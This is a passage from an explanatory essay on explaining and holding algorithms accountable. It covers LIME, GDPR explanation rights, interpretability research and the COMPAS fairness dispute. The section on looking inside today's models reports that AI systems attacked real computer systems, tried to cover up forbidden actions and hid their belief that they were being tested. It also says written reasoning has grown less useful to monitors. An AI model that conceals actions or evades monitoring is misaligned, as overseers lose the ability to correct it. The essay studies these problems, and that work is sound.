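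Suppose the spam filter that deleted a hospital's letter scored it on only two words, "urgent" and "click". LIME deletes different combinations of words from the letter and runs the filter on each version to get a score. It gives more weight to versions closer to the original. The scores and weights here are invented.

| Version of the letter | Filter's spam score | Weight for closeness | Score from LIME's formula |
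|---|---|---|---|
| Both words kept | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 |
| "Urgent" deleted | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| "Click" deleted | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Both words deleted | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

LIME then finds the formula whose scores best match the filter's. Let *f*(*z*) be the filter's score for version *z*, *g*(*z*) the formula's score and *π*(*z*) the weight for how close *z* is to the original letter. LIME chooses *g* to minimize the sum of *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))². Here the best formula adds 0.4 if "urgent" is present and 0.5 if "click" is present. The user would learn that both words counted against the letter and that "click" counted slightly more.

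The real method uses thousands of random versions of the text and limits the number of words in the explanation, because a list of hundreds would be too long to make sense of. For photographs, it greys out patches of the image instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people notice a bad classifier. They trained one to distinguish online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right 94 per cent of the time on test messages from the same source. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. Its accuracy on web pages from elsewhere was only 57.3 per cent. A second classifier, trained after the team had removed many of these misleading words, scored lower on the original test (88.6 per cent) but higher on the web pages (69 per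 cent). The original test scores therefore favoured the worse classifier. Most participants who saw explanations from both classifiers picked the better one, although they had no training in machine learning.

In another experiment, the team deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. They showed its answers, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

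These results are encouraging, but the flaws were easy to recognise once somebody pointed to them, because everyone knows that snow is not part of a wolf. If a medical program highlighted an unfamiliar pattern in a scan, a doctor might not know whether it was a mistake or a discovery. The wolf experiment also had no comparison group, so some students might have become more suspicious simply because the researchers asked them the same questions twice.

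### Lipton's and Rudin's objections

The formula for the hospital's letter adds up the effects of separate words, so it cannot express the effect of a combination. "Urgent" alone raises the filter's score by only 0.1 and "click" alone by 0.2, but together they raise it by 0.75. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and suggested reporting how well the formula fits.

The result also depends on choices the user never sees. If all four versions of the letter counted equally, the weights would be about 0.38 and 0.48 instead of 0.4 and 0.5. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined this kind of problem in LIME and found sources of uncertainty in its explanations. Dishonest companies could also exploit the method. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues, including one of LIME's inventors, built a classifier that judged people by race but detected the artificial inputs LIME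 uses and handled those without using race. LIME's explanations then pointed to harmless features.

In "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that researchers called their models "interpretable" without saying what they meant. The word could mean that a person can work through a model's whole calculation, that they can understand what each part does, or that they receive a plausible account of the answer afterwards. A simple formula with thousands of inputs is too long for a person to work through, as is a neural network. Lipton was particularly wary of accounts given afterwards, because a developer who adjusts them to please users may end up with persuasive but false explanations. He compared them with the reasons institutions give for choosing staff and students, where praise for "leadership" can disguise discrimination.

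Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, went further in a 2019 paper, arguing that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, she argued, nobody would need the black box. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user does not know which those are. She also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Her group had produced a short list of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, the commercial risk score.

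A medical example supports her. Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how an earlier project had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model that people could read had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital's records, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Using this prediction to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The project's neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern, and others like it, without their being able to detect them.

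Rudin's case is strongest for data of this kind, with a modest number of columns that each mean something, such as age or blood pressure. Courts, lenders and hospitals use a lot of such data. Her case is much weaker for photographs and language, where nobody has built a readable model that performs as well as a large neural network. Readable models do not always help their users either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's formula were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because the extra detail distracted them.

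### Does European law give a right to an explanation?

While computer scientists worked on tools for explaining algorithms, lawyers disagreed about whether anyone had to explain them at all. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two Oxford researchers, told computer scientists that it would create a "right to explanation", and newspapers repeated the claim. The dispute that followed was about a few short provisions in the regulation.

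| Provision | What it gives the person concerned |
|---|---|
| Article 22(1) | A right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions |
| Article 22(3) | Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, a right to human intervention, to give one's view and to contest the decision |
| Recital 71 | The same safeguards, and also an explanation of the decision |
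| Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | Notice of such decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The same information when the person asks for it |

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a particular decision. A lender can describe its scoring system before anyone applies, but it can explain an applicant's low score only after giving it. They took the popular "right to explanation" to mean a right to an explanation of the particular decision, and they looked for that right in each provision.

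Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation. Recitals introduce a European law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create rights. The omission from Article 22 looked deliberate, because the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in the binding text, and after negotiations the wording appeared only in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to inform people when they collect the data, before there is any decision to explain. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi thought Article 15 also covered only the general workings of a system. They called this a "right to be informed" and warned that the law might prove toothless.

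Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), answered that meaningful information about the logic of a decision is an explanation, whatever it is called. The information must be meaningful to the person concerned, who usually has no technical training, and good enough to let her use her other rights, for example by contesting the decision or recognising that she has a discrimination claim. They also rejected the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so someone who fully understands the model and knows the applicant's data also knows why she got her score. They feared that the first company sued would quote the opposing paper's title in its defence.

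Selbst and Powles were right that a complete account of a system would explain its decisions. But neither side thought the law required a complete account, and a partial one can be true and still useless to the applicant. A lender could tell her that it considers income, address and age without telling her which of them led to her rejection. Selbst and Powles doubted that such a bare list would count as "meaningful", so the dispute was over what that word requires. The point about the drafts was a good argument against reading a right into Article 22, but a much weaker one for limiting Article 15, which a person can use after a decision as well as before it.

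In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts. Before the ruling, a credit agency could argue that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

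A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of her credit score. The credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the agency disclosed nothing more, and she had to sue again to enforce the ruling. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an expert in the second lawsuit thought the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated the same way, so that she could check its account.

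In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the agency had reached the decision about her. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. In Burrell's terms, the ruling deals with both secrecy and lack of skill, and its treatment of trade secrets resembles Pasquale's qualified transparency.

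On the central question, the judges' view was much closer to that of Selbst and Powles. But the judges also suggested that a company might tell people the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which is similar to a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have produced a different outcome, for example that the bank would have granted a loan if the applicant had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000.

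If the spam filter deletes anything that scores above 0.5, a counterfactual explanation of why it deleted the hospital's letter could be that the letter would have arrived if it hadn't contained the word "click". This is exactly true, whereas LIME's formula was only approximate. But the letter would also have arrived if it hadn't contained the word "urgent". When several explanations are true, the company can choose the one that suits it. A lender, for example, might tell a rejected borrower about her income but not her postcode.

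*The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) still describes the right to an explanation as the main point of contention among scholars. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right, which Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* compares with the older rules. The GDPR's provisions apply to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, but Article 86 also covers decisions people make using the output of certain high-risk systems. Without it, a bank could avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve every score.

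### Who would use the information?

The Austrian customer needed years of litigation to get an answer about a phone contract, and few people would go that far. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale had already warned in 2017 that a right to information can give people an illusion of control when they need a practical way to stop the harm. Open Rights Group's *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR* reports that they called this the "transparency fallacy". They compared it with the consent forms people accept online without reading.

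Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a more general case against relying on transparency. "Seeing without Knowing", which appeared online in 2016, lists ten limits of the idea. Several of them apply even when a company is completely open:

- Disclosure changes nothing if nobody has the power to act on it, or if the company feels no shame.
- It can do harm, for instance by exposing the private data of the people in a system's records.
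- A company can use openness to hide things, by releasing so many documents that the important one is hard to find.
- Seeing the inside of a system is not the same as understanding it.
- A system that changes every week may no longer match the description its owner published last month.

Ananny and Crawford concluded that people should examine the employees, customers, data and rules that give a system's code its effects, as well as the code itself. For example, reading every line of Uber's software after the Tempe crash would have revealed the one-second delay before braking, but not that the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

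Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman argued in "Transparent to Whom?" (2019) that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people who are able to examine it and motivated to question it. Publishing a model does not create such an audience, since a newspaper may have no statistician to examine it and a consultant who works for the company has a reason not to be too critical.

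This point is more useful than a general complaint about transparency because it suggests what to spend money on. A regulator with twenty good engineers may achieve more with a confidential copy of a model than millions of customers with a public one. What counts as a good explanation also depends on who needs it. A rejected customer needs to know what to correct or contest, while an engineer at the regulator needs the data and a way to run the model on thousands of invented customers.

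Ananny and Crawford object mostly to transparency on its own, and few of its supporters thought it would be enough. Without disclosure, even the best regulator has to rely on what it can observe from outside. This can reveal a great deal, as when Buolamwini and Gebru found large differences in error rates in "Gender Shades" without seeing any code. But their tests could not have shown why a company had released such a program or what its managers knew.

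### Are machines held to a higher standard than people?

Some philosophers thought that critics of opaque machines were asking for explanations that people cannot give either. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully understand why lithium helps patients with bipolar disorder. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue that in medicine, a system's proven accuracy and reliability should matter more than whether anyone can explain it. He pointed out that doctors' explanations have often been wrong, and that treatments that made sense in theory have harmed patients.

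The same year, John Zerilli and colleagues asked in *Philosophy & Technology* whether people hold algorithms to a higher standard of explanation than they hold each other. A judge explaining a sentence mentions the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's remorse, but she could not describe what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues argued that it would be unfair to demand more of machines, and that giving reasons, at about the level people offer each other, should normally be enough.

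Psychologists have long known that people's explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. Turpin and colleagues found something very similar with language models, which gave plausible reasons for answers they had actually picked because of a pattern in the options.

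But a difference in testing weakens London's comparison with aspirin. Doctors trust drugs because the drugs have been tested on patients in controlled trials, while developers often test a predictive model only on old records. The pneumonia model's prediction about asthma would have passed such a test because it was true in the records. London could reply that he also wants models properly tested for the exact use the hospital intends. A trial might well have exposed the danger, but it would have put some patients with asthma at risk. A doctor who could read the model would have found the mistake before anyone was hurt.

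There are also reasons to ask more of a machine than of a judge. A harsh judge affects the people in one courtroom, and other judges can overturn her decisions, while a single program may score everyone in a country and make the same mistake about all of them. A machine is also easier to test. An auditor can run a program on the same case as often as necessary, changing only the defendant's race, but nobody can make a judge forget a case and hear it again. Zerilli and his colleagues argue persuasively that a machine need not come with a description of every calculation, but that doesn't mean people should accept as little evidence about a machine as they do about a person.

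### Looking inside today's models

Burrell's classifiers were small enough for a student to train, but large language models have up to trillions of adjustable numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of such a network do and how they combine. For years this work was the best hope of removing the opacity that comes from machine learning itself, rather than approximating the system from outside as LIME does.

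Two of the leading teams have given up complete understanding of models as their main goal. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress. A year later Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these produce behaviour. It now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

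This is partly because a complete account has proved difficult, and partly because developers need answers sooner. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write before answering, but Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models when they did so.

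One newer method translates a model's internal activity into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a list of numbers taken from inside the original model, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the team used this method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

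Lipton's worry about plausible explanations applies here too, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Reconstruction still has an advantage over an explanation that merely sounds right, because it gives researchers a score that gets worse when a description leaves too much out. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

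Some researchers remain ambitious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early on studying individual neurons. Many had concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, largely because of famous examples such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes these examples to ordinary design faults in an early image model. He reports that improving the design made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the model's last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers will have a much better starting point, but they will still have to explain how an enormous number of understandable parts produce one decision, which is the problem of scale that Burrell described.

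All these methods require access to a model's internals, which the leading companies do not give their customers. If a lender used such a model to reject an applicant, the applicant would have to rely on the developer or a regulator to inspect it.

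## What did the COMPAS dispute show about judging an algorithm?

Outsiders can learn a lot about a secret program by comparing its predictions with what happened later. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, did this with COMPAS, a program courts used to predict reoffending, and concluded that it was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, concluded from the same data that it was not. Both had correct figures, but they disagreed about what makes a risk score fair. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect score cannot meet both standards when one group reoffends more often than the other.

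### Seven thousand defendants in Broward County

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) illustrated its findings with pairs of defendants from Broward County, Florida. Police had arrested Dylan Fugett, who is white, and Bernard Parker, who is Black, for drug offences. Each had one earlier offence, an attempted burglary for Fugett and resisting arrest without violence for Parker. COMPAS gave Fugett a risk score of 3 out of 10 and Parker a 10. Police later arrested Fugett three more times on drug charges, while Parker had no further offences.

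One pair proves little, so the journalists also checked thousands of cases, using a method that ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes. Florida's open-records law allowed the team to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. Because the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, the team kept only the people assessed at that stage. They then looked these people up by name and date of birth in court and jail records. In a sample of 400 cases, about 4 per cent of the matches were wrong. The team counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and other minor violations.

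COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The journalists grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk". They had two years of records for 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
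| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica focused on COMPAS's errors. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled higher-risk, while white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than their Black counterparts to be labelled low-risk. ProPublica calculated that, even after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences, the current charge and later reoffending, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher-risk score.

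### Northpointe's reply

That summer, Northpointe's researchers replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether he will reoffend, so she needs the score to mean the same thing whatever his race. COMPAS came close to meeting this standard. As the table shows, 63 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants it labelled higher risk went on to reoffend.

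In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used ProPublica's data to test COMPAS against Northpointe's standard, which she calls "predictive parity". She found that COMPAS met it whether "higher risk" meant any score above 4 or only scores further up the scale. The program was also roughly "calibrated", meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. But at every cut-off she examined, Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to be labelled higher risk than white defendants who did not.

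Northpointe's standard, that a risk label be equally reliable for both races, suits the judge. A defendant who would not reoffend is better served by ProPublica's, which compares how often such people are wrongly labelled higher-risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of those who were Black received that label, against 23 per cent of those who were white. Equal reliability would not reassure a Black defendant in this group. Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar who analysed the language of the dispute, lists the choice of error measure first among the two sides' strategies of argument.

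### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two standards conflict by writing down how four quantities are related in any group of defendants:

- *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, also called the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk.
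- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but are labelled higher risk.

The relation is:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program works equally well for two groups by two measures. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people it labels high risk reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 35 per cent of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.35). In one group 50 per cent of people reoffend, and in the other 40 per cent do.

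| For every 1,000 people | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders labelled higher risk (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Everyone labelled higher risk, if 60% of them reoffend | 542 | 433 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled higher risk | 217 | 173 |
| False positive rate | 217 ÷ 500 = 43% | 173 ÷ 600 = 29% |

The group that reoffends more has more people labelled high risk. Since the label is wrong 40 per cent of the time in both groups, that group also has more people wrongly labelled. It has fewer non-reoffenders too, so a larger share of them are wrongly labelled. The calculation does not depend on race or on how the program works.

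Northpointe could have reduced the false positive rate for Black defendants only by missing more Black reoffenders or letting PPV differ between groups. Chouldechova calculated that if PPV had to stay at 59 per cent, lowering the rate to that for white defendants would mean missing about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders. She thought it might sometimes be better to let PPV differ a little, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group, so that a score of 5 could count as higher risk for a white defendant but not for a Black one.

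Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions. The score should be calibrated in each group, so that 60 per cent of people with a score of 0.6 reoffend. People who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do. Call these two averages *x* and *y*. When a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so:

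*p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*

If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, two different values of *p* can satisfy this equation only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means that every prediction is certain and correct. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and his colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if one of these two cases nearly holds. The result also applies to judges who estimate risk without a computer.

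### Which mistakes matter?

A more accurate program than COMPAS would have wrongly labelled fewer people of both races, so the proofs do not show that COMPAS was as fair as it could have been. They also do not show which standard to give up, which depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which higher-risk defendants get the longest permitted sentence and the rest get the shortest. If the difference were ten months, Black people in Broward County who would not have reoffended would serve about two months more on average than their white counterparts. But some agencies use high scores to choose people for help, such as drug treatment, and then people with wrongly low scores lose out.

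False positive rates can also mislead. Suppose the county's police had arrested another 1,000 Black people for trivial offences, and that all of them had low scores and never reoffended. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45 to 29 per cent, although nobody would have been treated better and 1,000 people would have been treated worse. This is a good reason not to judge a program by this rate alone. Still, the rate measures a real burden on innocent people, which Northpointe's figures leave out.

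### The comparison with untrained people

An imperfect program may still be better than the people it advises. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested this by comparing COMPAS with 400 people recruited online. Each person read 50 short descriptions of real Broward County defendants, covering age, sex, the charge and criminal history, and predicted who would reoffend within two years. The researchers pooled the 20 answers about each defendant. According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the pooled answers were right 67 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. A formula using only a defendant's age and number of earlier convictions did about as well.

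The participants did not know the defendants' race, but they made similar mistakes to the program. Among defendants who did not reoffend, they wrongly predicted that 37 per cent of Black defendants and 27 per cent of white defendants would, compared with 40 and 25 per cent for COMPAS. If Black defendants have longer criminal records on average, a person or program that relies on those records will tend to make these mistakes.

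Dressel and Farid stressed that COMPAS had 137 pieces of information about each defendant. Northpointe, by then trading as equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these described a person's needs and were not used in the risk score. The objection corrects the comparison but hardly helps the company, because a score based on only a few facts is easier to replace with a simple public formula, as Cynthia Rudin's group also found with its short list of rules.

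The experiment was kinder to people than a courtroom is. The participants had only a few relevant facts to consider, and after every prediction they learned whether they had been right. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated it and got nearly the same result, then changed the conditions. When they asked about violent crime, which only 11 per cent of the defendants went on to commit, people who received no feedback were right 60 per cent of the time and COMPAS 89 per cent. (Predicting that nobody would be violent would also have scored 89 per cent.)

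It is fairer to compare how well participants and algorithms rank people by risk. In one test, participants read fuller descriptions of offenders from another state and were not told whether their predictions were right. The half they rated riskiest included 58 per cent of those who later returned to prison. The half with the highest scores on the LSI-R, a rival questionnaire, included 74 per cent. Judges rarely learn whether their predictions were right, so these conditions are closer to theirs. But neither study tested judges, who have experience that the participants lacked.

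### Eric Loomis's sentence

Seven weeks after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) on whether a judge could use a secret score when sentencing. Prosecutors had accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report containing the scores carried a warning that they were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless mentioned them when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

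Loomis argued that he could not challenge his score because Northpointe would not reveal how it weighed the facts. The court answered that he had seen the same report as the judge and could check its 21 questions and answers about his record, including the 12 arrests it listed. This only partly met his objection, because he could have shown that he had 11 arrests instead of 12 but not whether the difference affected his score.

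Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. He thought being a man counted against him, while the state said the program only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court approved the practice without settling who was right, because it thought a score that ignored sex would be wrong about both men and women. ProPublica's data support the court's reasoning. In Broward County, which did not use Northpointe's separate test for women, 61 per cent of the men rated "high" reoffended, compared with 48 per cent of the women.

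Loomis lost, but the court limited how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports must also warn that the method is secret, that scores describe groups instead of individuals, and that some studies suggest they overstate minority offenders' risk. They must add that nobody has tested the scores on Wisconsin's population and that Northpointe did not design them for sentencing. In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records.

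*Algorithmic Injustice*, a law-journal article, argues that the ruling failed to protect defendants' right to due process. The warnings are certainly weak, since a judge who reads them learns to be careful with a score but not how much to discount it. The requirement for independent reasons is stronger, but the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and if that is true, the score added nothing. If a score does affect a sentence, the defendant has good reason to want to know how the score was calculated. The court's best reply was that scores can help judges find low-risk offenders who do not need to go to prison.

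### Discrimination without intent

Loomis did not claim racial discrimination, and American law would have made such a claim difficult. Barocas and Selbst (2016) had already explained in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* why the law fits programs that learn from data badly. They concentrated on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids two forms of employment discrimination. "Disparate treatment" means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. "Disparate impact" means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than another, even unintentionally.

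Barocas and Selbst thought that most discrimination by such programs would be unintentional, which makes disparate treatment hard to prove. The discrimination can come from the data, as with Amazon's hiring tool, or from someone's choice of what the program should predict. A claim of disparate impact looks more promising, but an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. A program that accurately predicts performance would often pass this test, even if the differences it predicts come from earlier injustice. A worker could still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt, but she would need to know a lot about the program to find one.

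The COMPAS dispute shows that whether a racial disparity counts as unlawful discrimination depends on which law applies. In Broward County, 41 per cent of Black defendants received a low-risk label, compared with 65 per cent of white defendants, a ratio of 0.63. That is well below the four-fifths threshold for hiring, but Title VII, which covers employment, doesn't apply to bail or sentencing. A defendant would have to rely on the Constitution, and in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) the US Supreme Court held that statistics showing racial disparities in death sentences were not enough without proof of intentional discrimination in the defendant's own case.

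Barocas and Selbst traced the difficulty to a disagreement about the purpose of discrimination law. On the "anticlassification" view, the law should stop people in authority from sorting others by race. On the "antisubordination" view, it should improve the position of groups that society has kept down. Chouldechova's suggestion of separate cut-offs would mean sorting defendants by race, which the first view forbids, to reduce a burden on Black defendants, which the second might require. Researchers can calculate the drawbacks of each choice, but those calculations cannot settle which view is right.

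### Problems with the data

ProPublica published its data, and hundreds of researchers used them to test definitions of fairness. Three years later Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the data. The journalists had correctly left out people who had not reoffended but could not be followed for a full two years, but they had kept reoffenders who were assessed equally late. The data therefore contained too many reoffenders. Correcting this reduced the overall reoffending rate from 45 to about 36 per cent.

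The mistake did not affect ProPublica's main finding. A false positive rate is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, and a false negative rate only among those who did, so too many reoffenders in the data changes neither. It does change PPV, the figure Northpointe relied on. With the corrected base rate, Chouldechova's formula gives a PPV of about 52 per cent for all defendants, compared with ProPublica's 61, which means that nearly half of the people labelled higher risk would not have reoffended.

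A deeper problem is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova pointed out that American police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes in 2015. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates reflects policing rather than behaviour. COMPAS could then meet Northpointe's standard in the arrest data while exaggerating the risk that Black defendants pose. ProPublica's error rates would also be unreliable, because some of the people it counted as not reoffending had reoffended without being caught.

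The debate about Black and white defendants also left out Hispanic defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to compare them with other defendants and reported evidence of disparate impact on them.

### The case as a standard example

In "It's COMPASlicated" (2021), Michelle Bao and colleagues criticised computer scientists for routinely testing new methods on COMPAS and similar data. A researcher can reduce the gap in false positive rates on ProPublica's spreadsheet without knowing anything about bail, and the result may be useless to a court. The data also contain many errors, and a method that makes predictions match the records more evenly across groups may only reproduce the bias in whom the police arrest.

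Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) reviewed 310 articles for *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* and made a similar complaint about the whole field. They argued that researchers often reduce fairness to a single formula, although the outcome also depends on the people and organisations that use the program. Their example of a technical approach was a risk score for prisoners, with COMPAS as the typical case.

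Even careful writers have misreported ProPublica's findings. *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 paper about regulation, states that the program's errors led to lighter sentences or parole for more white reoffenders than Black ones. ProPublica had not shown this. It calculated error rates by comparing pretrial scores with later arrests, not with judges' decisions.

Judges may also ignore a score. When the economist Megan Stevenson studied a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions, she found only a small increase in the number of defendants released before trial. Most of that increase disappeared within a few years as judges returned to their old habits.

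## What did "algorithmic accountability" come to mean?

ProPublica could publish COMPAS's error rates, but it could not make Northpointe or the courts answer for them. During the 2010s, people began to use the phrase "algorithmic accountability" for arrangements to make the people behind an algorithm answer for it. Some early writers on the subject wanted journalists to investigate algorithms, and others wanted mathematical proof that an organisation had followed its own rules. By 2020, scholars were also asking who has to answer to whom, and what happens when the answer is inadequate.

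### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The worry is older than machine learning. Between 1985 and 1987 a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Its manufacturer had left out the hardware safety locks of earlier models and relied on software instead. One fault in the software appeared only when an operator corrected a typing mistake quickly. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used this case to explain why it is so hard to get anyone to answer for harm involving computers. She described four barriers:

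- Many hands: programmers, managers, manufacturers and hospital staff all contribute to the harm, and no single person brings it about alone.
- Bugs: people come to see faults in software as a natural hazard, like bad weather, and stop asking whether somebody was careless.
- The computer as scapegoat: a clerk who says "the computer made a mistake" often ends the conversation.
- Ownership without liability: software companies claim all the rights of an owner, while their licences disclaim responsibility for any damage.

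A large program will almost certainly contain some faults, so the second excuse is sometimes fair. Nissenbaum therefore wanted explicit standards of care for programmers, to help people tell a careless fault from an unavoidable one. She also wanted software makers to be strictly liable for harm, meaning they would have to pay even if they had been careful.

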